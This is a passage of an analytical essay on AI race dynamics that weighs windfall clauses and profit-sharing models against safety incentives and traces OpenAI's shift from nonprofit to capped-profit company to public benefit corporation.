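The Oxford researchers' illustrative windfall function would take roughly 10% of the profit of a company whose profit was 2% of gross world product (GWP). A pledge of that size (0.1) does very little for safety. If the company's profit were 1% of GWP, it would owe less than 1% of that profit, and safety would hardly change. The function never takes as much as 65% of a company's profit.

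Both firms are better off with the pledge. The leader gives up most of the prize, but its chance of getting one rises from 40% to near certainty. This is why Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. If disaster is likely, a firm will probably never collect the prize, so it loses little by agreeing to share it.

They measure this by finding the highest donation enmity at which firms would still rather pledge the whole prize than have no clause. When two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, that limit is about 0.42, so the firms would agree to give everything away if they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. The threshold falls to 33 cents with five firms instead of two, and to 29 cents with two firms and an enmity of 1.

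These firms sign before they know who will lead. If they turn out to be evenly matched, they will be completely safe only if there is nothing left to compete for, so the pledge has to cover the whole prize. Firms that already know their positions can be completely safe with a smaller pledge, as in the table. Once a firm that signed early knew its position, it would usually still prefer the clause to no clause, though the leader would want to negotiate a smaller pledge. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause would be worse off for signing.

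### How much the firms value the donations

The result depends heavily on d. At d = 1 the multiplier is (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1, so the leader's safety stays at 0.40 however much it pledges. The pledge works like the levy on profit after all costs, reducing every payoff by the same proportion. The profit-motive objection therefore holds in this model too for a firm that cares only about its own profit. Sharing makes the race safer only if the people in charge get something they value from the donation, whoever wins.

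The d of 0.2 in the table is generous, because it means a company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. If it valued the dollar at 20 cents, a pledge of half the prize would raise safety from 0.40 to only 0.48. The leader's expected value would fall from 0.40 to 0.29, so it wouldn't sign. In this example, no pledge would benefit the leader unless it valued a donated dollar at about 29 cents or more. A founder who wants AI to benefit humanity might value it that highly, but an outside investor who wants a return probably wouldn't.

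Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner and loser value the donation equally. Larks disputes this in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, arguing that whoever runs the winning company would gain influence over the money. If the winner values a donated dollar at 80 cents because it chooses the recipients, and the loser values it at 20 cents, a pledge of half the prize raises enmity from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers safety from 0.40 to 0.33. The model's results therefore support Larks's warning and the remedy of fixing the recipients in advance.

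### If a rival refuses to sign

To deal with holdouts, Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, in which the pledges take effect only after every competitor has signed. No firm then risks being the only one bound. But one refusal stops the whole scheme, and a firm that expects to win easily has good reason to refuse.

In the model, a pledge by one company could still help. If the leader alone pledges half the prize and the other numbers stay as in the table, its safety rises to 0.57. The follower also values the donation, so it minds losing less and is less tempted to cut corners.

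This depends on the leader's capability staying the same after it signs. Investors might move their money to the rival, which would shrink the lead. If the lead fell from 0.2 to below 0.14, the leader would have to be less careful than it was without a pledge. A lone signatory is also at a disadvantage in the contest for 100, where it spends less and usually loses.

### If a disaster ruins only one firm

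Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster destroys the value of AI for every firm. That fits a catastrophe in which people lose control of the technology, or an accident after which governments ban it. But a data leak or a failed product might destroy one company and help its competitors.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game with this second kind of risk. Two companies compete for at least five rounds, and after the fifth the game has a 20% chance of ending each round. A safe move takes a company forward one step and has a cost, while an unsafe move takes it forward one and a half steps but raises its own risk of a setback. A setback wipes out all that company's earnings, including any prize, but does not affect the other company's earnings.

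When a failure hurts only the firm that fails, the follower has a reason to wait, because it may benefit if the leader fails. In the Armstrong race, suppose the leader's failure leaves the follower with something worth 0.5, as much as the leader's success would. The leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.70 without any pledge. A windfall clause makes the most difference when one firm's mistake would hurt all the firms.

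Even then, the firms in this model weigh only their own losses. Unless they care about the victims, they count a disaster that kills many people only as the loss of the prize.

### If money isn't the reason for the rivalry

A pledge reduces enmity in this model because the winner keeps less money for the loser to resent. Some rivalries have other causes, such as prestige or fear of a hostile state.

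If half of the firms' enmity of 0.5 comes from motives like these, pledging half the prize raises safety to 0.48 instead of 0.72. Pledging the entire prize would raise it only to 0.64. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of their analysis.

The size of this part of the rivalry is an empirical question, and none of these models includes an estimate of it. Public remarks by the companies' leaders are mixed evidence. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. Fudenberg and Koh, who report the exchange, take it as a sign that each company would like to slow down if the others did. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

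### A smaller prize in later models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from competition for a prize. In its model, three labs each divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger models. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At the end, each surviving lab has a business of fixed value, and the labs also compete for one large commercial prize, which early arrivals are more likely to win.

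When that prize makes up half of everything at stake, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into research, and the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. When Gan cut the prize to a quarter of the total, research fell to 8.4% of computing power and the risk of catastrophe fell to 49%. If arriving early gave no advantage in winning the prize, the risk would be 12%.

The labs could cut the contested prize to a quarter by splitting half of it equally among themselves. To get the same reduction by giving money to outsiders, they would have to give away two-thirds of the prize. Taking the same percentage of everything a lab owns, including its secure business, would not affect the race, for the reason given at the start of this section.

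Gan's figures illustrate how the forces interact and do not forecast real risks. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that labs would put half their computing power into research. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains on average 44% of the difference between racing and a common speed limit, rather than 65%.

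Most of the remaining risk arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, since its rivals bear the rest. Profit sharing doesn't correct this, but a speed limit on all three does. If one lab alone slows to that limit, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction they would achieve if all three did so.

For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to leave the pace of the race unchanged. In September 2026, six companies signed this voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the audits can lower the risk, but each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster. Sharing the technology instead of the profits, by publishing every research finding immediately, would slow the labs to the common pace because none could get ahead.

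*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. For the same total resources, more firms mean more speed and less safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A clause that only makes winning less attractive may have little effect on these firms, since they already expect no gain from winning. They might respond better to a scheme that reduces the harm they suffer from losing the race.

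### Profit-seeking firms that hold back

The profit motive can also restrain a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

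If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into keeping pace with safety research. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable, so it matters what each firm expects the other to do. Keeping pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

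This weakens the claim that profit-seeking by itself causes an AI race. It adds little to the case for profit sharing, though, because taking a constant share of the firms' profits leaves them facing the same choices.

The same holds in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can stop developing the technology but can't start again. A firm has reason to continue while the percentage growth in its profit from further development exceeds the rate at which disaster becomes more likely. A flat levy doesn't change that percentage, and a schedule with rising rates reduces it only slightly under the Oxford proposal. For a company whose profit is 2% of GWP, a 1% rise in profit would increase what it keeps by 0.89%.

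In two papers, Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about how information about rivals affects a race. In the Armstrong race, teams choose their safety levels once, and knowing that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm that slows down can expect its rival to notice and slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's account seems closer to a race that lasts for years, provided the labs can see what their rivals are doing.

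### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

A windfall clause pays its recipients regardless of what they did during the race. Another approach is to promise a rival part of the benefits if it holds back. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. O'Keefe and colleagues made a weaker connection between sharing and rivalry, suggesting that paying out a windfall across borders could make countries less hostile in competing for AI's benefits.

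Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculated how much a rival would need to receive. Tan describes the windfall clause as a treaty that pays the player who comes second. This differs from the Oxford proposal, which doesn't pay the losing side.

In Tan's model, two states can deploy AGI, and a disaster would hurt both equally. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of going safely, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each state. If the winner takes everything, a state does better by going first once AGI is worth more than 12.5, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. The possible disaster doesn't affect this comparison, since the state expects the same loss from it whether it goes first or second.

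But a state that deploys doesn't benefit from doing so until AGI is worth 37.5, and the two states together don't benefit until it is worth 62.5. When AGI is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, each state would deploy even though it expected to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

A promise to give the loser 40% of the benefits would raise the point at which a state rushes to deploy from 12.5 to 62.5. Promising the 40% to a third party instead would raise it only to 20.8, and the winner would have to give the third party 80% to reach 62.5. Sharing with the rival has a larger effect because it makes losing more attractive as well as making winning less attractive.

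In Tan's model, the possible disaster does not affect a state's choice to wait or deploy, but only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys when the first would have, with the same risk. If waiting gave both states more time for safety research, it would reduce the danger, and a larger possible disaster would be a reason to wait.

Tan also considers a state that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This belief gives the state another reason to go first, which sharing the benefits doesn't remove. If the state puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first appears to reduce the expected harm from disaster by 10, enough to offset the full cost of deployment. Even if the two states split the benefits equally, that state would prefer to go first whatever AGI was worth. Tan attributes such reasoning to the founders of several AI companies,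 including Anthropic and xAI.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states do better to pause if losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with what a state gains by winning. They also find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. A credible promise to share the benefits would be one way to reduce that advantage.

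The results suggest that the trailing state may most need the promise of shared benefits. In one case, the leading state prefers to pause, but the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. In another, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat. A state that is cheated loses less if the benefits are shared, but the states still need some way to detect cheating.

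They would also need to trust the winner to pay, and no court could force a state with a decisive military advantage to do so. Payments during the race, such as access to current AI systems or computing power, would require less of this trust. They could also stop as soon as the recipient broke the agreement, though payments that helped the recipient build stronger AI might make cheating easier.

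## OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025

From December 2015 until March 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders. It then let investors in but capped their returns until October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. If private ownership and profit-seeking cause the AI race, OpenAI should have had little reason to race in its first three years.

### Racing Google without shareholders

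In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and later became OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk to suggest a new AI lab. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's replies.

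Altman didn't want the researchers' rewards to depend on what the lab built. Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology, and staff would receive a salary plus a stake in Y Combinator's startups. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes him explaining the nonprofit form in 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

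OpenAI was competing with Google for staff before it launched. Hours before the launch, Altman told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Greg Brockman, a co-founder, asked how far to go in matching offers from Google and Facebook. Musk told him to pay whatever it took, or they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

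Plans for computing power grew just as quickly. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, wrote that OpenAI needed to get the best AI results every year, go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI (2024) published his message in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Six months after Sutskever's message, Musk warned that the lab was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

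Nobody at OpenAI owned a share of what it was building, but the founders said they feared what a rival would do with AGI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one. The founders seem to have reasoned much like the state in Tan's model that trusts its own AI more than its rival's.

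At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google, not OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt's job was to discredit Musk, but Musk's own emails about DeepMind also support his claim.

People who blame profit for the race can fairly reply that OpenAI joined a competition that Google and other large for-profit companies were already in. Its early years as a charity therefore don't show whether charities would have started one by themselves.

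The founders were also thinking about money by 2017. They spent that summer negotiating with Musk over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority ownership and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September email that they had let "the idea of financial return" within a few years drive their decisions. The talks broke down over control, and OpenAI (2025) alleges in its court filing that the other founders refused Musk's demands for it.

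The emails show a lot of pressure to hire and build faster, but no decision to cut safety work. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The two sides in a lawsuit influenced which messages became public, so the record may be skewed.

Even so, the nonprofit years count against the strict form of the profit-motive objection. OpenAI had no owners then, but it still bid up salaries, planned for as much computing power as it could get and constantly compared itself with a rival.

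### From donations to capped returns

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people he had talked to were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite for investments". Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, pointed out how well funded the competition was. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing costs, and its parent company had made about $20 billion in profit.

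In an email that OpenAI later released, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he called the only path that could "hold a candle to Google". The others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI's leaders also considered selling digital tokens but dropped the idea. By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in. Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported that four or five large companies seemed willing to buy it "just for access reasons", meaning they cared more about getting the technology than about the return.

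The final version came a year later, when OpenAI (2019) announced a new company in *OpenAI LP*. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors and employees became limited partners, who could share in its profits but did not run it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the partners' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed papers, with a warning in a large purple box, accepting that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns.

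Altman told Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". He added that possible investors in the next round seemed to like the structure. Vice, citing Wired, described the change at the time as an effort to compete with corporate labs such as DeepMind.

### Who got paid, and how much

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which was a high limit. TechCrunch noted in 2019 that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect.

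According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an analyst's summary, profits were to go first to the earliest investors and employees, up to their caps, then to Microsoft, and last to the nonprofit. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps totaled about $272 billion. On that estimate, the nonprofit would receive little or nothing if OpenAI paid out $200 billion over its lifetime, but about $728 billion if it paid out $1 trillion. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low.

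The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The post concludes that OpenAI is better described as a company that tended to negotiate profit caps than as a capped-profit company.

The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the forum post, OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years. After ten increases, a cap of 6 would become 37, and a cap of 100 would become 619. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never get closer to the cap.

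### Would a cap of 100 put anyone off?

A hypothetical investor has $1 billion to put into an AI lab. The investment has a 90% chance of losing everything, a 9% chance of returning $20 billion because the lab becomes a successful business, and a 1% chance of returning $1 trillion because the lab builds AGI first.

| Outcome | Chance | Return with no cap | Return with a cap of 100 | Return with a cap of 10 |
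|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab fails | 90% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It becomes a good business | 9% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| It builds AGI first | 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected return | | $11.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $1 billion |

The cap of 100 times the investment removes about three-quarters of the expected return, but the investor can still expect $2.8 billion for $1 billion. At a cap of 10, the investor only breaks even on average. The single-digit caps of 2021 would have put this investor off, but by then the company looked much less likely to fail. An investor who thinks a lab has an even chance of reaching a cap of 6 can expect to triple their money.

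A cap can still change which risks an investor wants the lab to take. Suppose skipping safety tests would raise the chance of building AGI first from 1% to 2%, but would also cause accidents that cut the chance of a good business from 9% to 3%. Without a cap, the extra chance of AGI is worth $10 billion to the investor and the accidents cost $1.2 billion, so the investor would want the lab to skip the tests. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the extra chance is worth only $1 billion, so the investor would want the lab to run them. If the accidents cut the chance of a good business only to 6%, the investor would want the lab to skip the tests even with the cap.

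Unlike a levy on profit after all costs, a cap takes money only from the most extreme successes, which makes long shots less attractive.

But the money the cap takes from the investor goes to the nonprofit, which gives the nonprofit the opposite incentive. In the example, the nonprofit's expected return from this stake is $9 billion, all of it from the 1% chance of AGI. Skipping the tests would double that to $18 billion, and the nonprofit would lose nothing if the ordinary business failed. Its directors could not keep the money for themselves, and their legal duty was to the mission. Still, any director who thought mainly about how much the nonprofit would have to spend had a reason to skip the tests.

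A fixed cap also gives investors a reason to hurry. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a return of 100 times the investment is worth about 39 times the investment today if it arrives in ten years, and 15 times if it arrives in twenty. Growth during a delay can compensate an uncapped investor, but not one whose return has already reached the cap. The reported 20% annual increase in the cap would have removed this reason to hurry, at the nonprofit's expense.

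In a message to Elon Musk in October 2022, Sam Altman said that he had never held equity in OpenAI and that the capped structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". On paper, that power was a much stronger restraint than the cap, because it could take away an investor's whole return.

### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

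The promise addresses the race far more directly than the cap does. In the Armstrong race model, a trailing company that kept the promise would not care who won, so the leader could take every precaution. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it would merge with such a project even if investors received less, or nothing.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to AGI. A lab founded out of distrust of the leading competitor will probably be slow to decide that a competitor deserves its help. A rival in the lead would also have to believe the promise, because it would still feel pressed to hurry if it expected OpenAI to keep competing.

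Microsoft's first investment weakened the promise a year after OpenAI made it. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, had made the clause his top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed in 2019, he found that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of his notes. Amodei recalls thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The veto covered mergers, so OpenAI could still have stopped competing on its own, but it would have needed the consent of Microsoft, which had invested in its success, to hand its staff and technology to a safer rival.

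There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the promise. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, when its board briefly discussed one with Anthropic after dismissing Altman. Those talks arose from a leadership crisis, not from any announcement that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

The promise remained after the cap ended. Under the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published a newer statement of the company's aims, *Our principles*, which reportedly omits the promise. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

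### Microsoft's money and ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced the cap, it wrote that it would focus on research rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI.

Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said in its announcement that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It planned to license some of its technology instead, mainly through Microsoft. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license anything and wouldn't do so if it conflicted with the mission.

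The agreement also limited Microsoft's profits by ending its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In principle, this should have made Microsoft less eager for OpenAI to reach AGI first. It also gave Microsoft a strong reason to want good products before then. The clause ended in April 2026, according to Willison.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the cap, the Charter and the nonprofit's control were all in force. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had given the public only limited access. In the same week of February 2023, Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Musk started xAI in March, and Google combined its two main AI labs in April. By that autumn Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI.

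OpenAI, which capped its investors' profits, released its chatbot first, and a company with no such cap hurried to catch up. The cap may still have had some effect, since OpenAI might have released products even sooner without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The cap did not prevent the release that did most to speed up the commercial race, and the chief executive who oversaw that release had no shares in OpenAI.

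One explanation is that the cap limited investors' returns but not how much money OpenAI needed. Each larger model cost more to train, and to pay for it OpenAI had to convince investors that they would get at least some of their return. A popular product was good evidence of that. Each investor's cap was a multiple of the amount invested, so every new investment also raised the total that investors could collect before the nonprofit received its share.

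### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, and announced only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever, who sat on the board, had given other directors about 70 pages of messages and documents. He alleged in accompanying memos that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about safety procedures.

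Microsoft learned that the board was removing Altman only moments before it happened. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares, some for millions of dollars. Within hours, Thrive suspended the deal and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him.

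Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, also signed it, although she had supplied some of the material in Sutskever's memos. Helen Toner, a director, thought the company would fall apart unless the board reversed Altman's dismissal. Sutskever later testified that he believed OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman didn't come back.

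Altman returned in less than five days. Sutskever, Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him after close discussions with Altman.

The board held all the formal control rights in this dispute, and Microsoft and Thrive held none. But the investors could withhold money, and the staff could leave for a company that was ready to hire them. The cap did not weaken the employees' interest in the share sale, because it did not reduce gains below it. Some employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or a belief that the board had behaved badly, and it is unclear from the events how much the money mattered to them.

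The crisis is less direct evidence about the race than it appears, because the board was not trying to delay a model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the allegations about safety procedures in Sutskever's memos, though directors may well have cared about candour because they needed accurate information to judge safety.

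The crisis does show how much a board would have risked by slowing OpenAI down against the wishes of its staff and investors. A director who wanted to hold back an important model after 2023 had good reason to expect the same threats. The power to cancel everyone's equity for safety's sake looks even harder to use, since the employees holding that equity could have left.

### Investors ask for the cap to go

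In August 2024, as OpenAI negotiated a new round of funding, Fortune (2024) considered why a large technology company would invest despite OpenAI's limit on returns. It concluded that companies such as Apple probably wanted to stay close to OpenAI and secure access to its technology. Zilis had reported the same motive six years earlier. A cap would matter little to an investor with that motive.

Financial investors did notice the cap. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if the company didn't convert to a conventional for-profit structure within two years. That December, OpenAI (2024) argued in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors committing such large sums needed ordinary equity.

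OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control as well as the cap. In May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It still planned to replace its profit-sharing units with ordinary stock and remove the caps. According to Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati in The Information, OpenAI maintained that these changes would satisfy its commitments to investors such as Thrive and SoftBank.

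If OpenAI was right, the investors were willing to accept a charity appointing the directors, but not a cap on their returns. They may have cared more about cash-flow rights than control rights. After November 2023, they also had reason to think that the charity's control would do them little harm.

SoftBank's investment terms roughly indicate how much it valued the change. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* (2025) reports that SoftBank had committed $30 billion and could have cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to convert. Another account puts the investment at $40 billion, half of which depended on the restructuring and the end of the cap. So between a third and a half of the money depended on the change. Nobody can say how much of that was due to the cap alone, because the conversion also gave investors ordinary shares, which OpenAI could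 more easily list on a stock exchange.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI could have raised money by selling uncapped shares to new investors while leaving the existing caps in place, including Microsoft's. He also doubts that investors who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would have demanded refunds once it was worth $500 billion. This is a strong argument against the claim that OpenAI had no choice, but the company also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and Microsoft was unlikely to agree without getting something in return.

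The cap probably did not restrain OpenAI in the years up to 2023, because investors' returns were still far below it. An investor who had bought in when the company was worth $3 billion would reach a return of 100 times only at a value of about $300 billion, or more once the shares that OpenAI issued to others are counted. Under the cap, OpenAI took billions from Microsoft, released ChatGPT and reached a value of $157 billion.

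By 2025 the company was valued at $300 billion and then $500 billion. An investor who had bought in at $86 billion, with returns capped at six times the investment, would have reached the cap at a valuation only slightly above $500 billion. Investors insisted on removing the cap just as it came close to limiting their returns, which suggests that it could have restrained fundraising if OpenAI had kept it. Altman gave employees a similar reason in May 2025, saying that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

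That explanation fits the evidence from both periods better than the claim that the cap never had any effect. But it supports only a modest conclusion about the race between AI companies. Losing $10 billion or $20 billion from SoftBank would have left OpenAI with fewer chips and perhaps slowed its research. It would not have slowed Google, Anthropic or xAI, none of which had a cap, and SoftBank could have offered them the money instead.

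## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's profit cap ended on 28 October 2025, when the company completed a reorganisation it had planned for more than a year. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and its nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Investors gained the right to unlimited returns, and the Foundation exchanged its claim to everything above the caps for a fixed share of the company. The Foundation also kept the right to choose the company's directors, which it would have lost under OpenAI's first plan.

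### Two attorneys general and a change of plan

In December 2024, OpenAI set out its first plan, which would turn the business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of it. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had already opened a review in October, when news of the plan first appeared. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, was also investigating.

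The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI because a charity controlled it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held there. Delaware's law on PBCs gives nobody a similar role, so a company without a charity at the top could probably have made the same change without asking either official.

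In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but its critics still objected. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of the legal arguments in a petition against the conversion "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October. The next day Jennings announced that she would not object, and OpenAI closed the deal. Both officials agreed not to oppose the transaction in return for about 20 commitments, but neither endorsed all of it.

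### What OpenAI promised

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.

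On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary test for a PBC, which lets directors weigh a product's risks against the money it would bring in.

The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and it has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director.

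If these commitments work as written, they let people with no duty to make money stop a product that would be very profitable, which neither a windfall clause nor a profit cap does.

The agreements don't define "safety and security", which leaves OpenAI some room to interpret the phrase narrowly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, thinks OpenAI might exclude most business decisions from it, including when to release a model and how to use its computing power. Release timing and computing use largely determine how fast a lab races.

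The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material cut in the shares' rights, and he can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The agreement gives him no express veto, but he can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent.

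A more practical weakness is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same board. According to Not For Private Gain, in September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who was not also a director of the company. If the Foundation's board wanted to replace the company's directors, every member except Kolter would have to give up their own seat on the company's board.

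OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put both on the boards of the Foundation and the public benefit corporation. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

### Who received what

The deal valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. The Foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

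The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares later. OpenAI said the Foundation would get "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not say how much. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion.

Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that achieve AGI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up several powers over OpenAI, including the right to be its first choice of computing supplier. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

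These terms seem more likely to speed up the race than slow it. They lifted a restriction on how OpenAI could raise money, committed it to an enormous amount of computing power, and allowed its largest outside investor to become a direct competitor.

### The old claim and the new stake

Before the conversion, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever was left after investors and employees had collected up to their caps. It now owns 26% of the company. Whether it gained or lost depends on the total of the capped claims and how much the company will eventually be worth.

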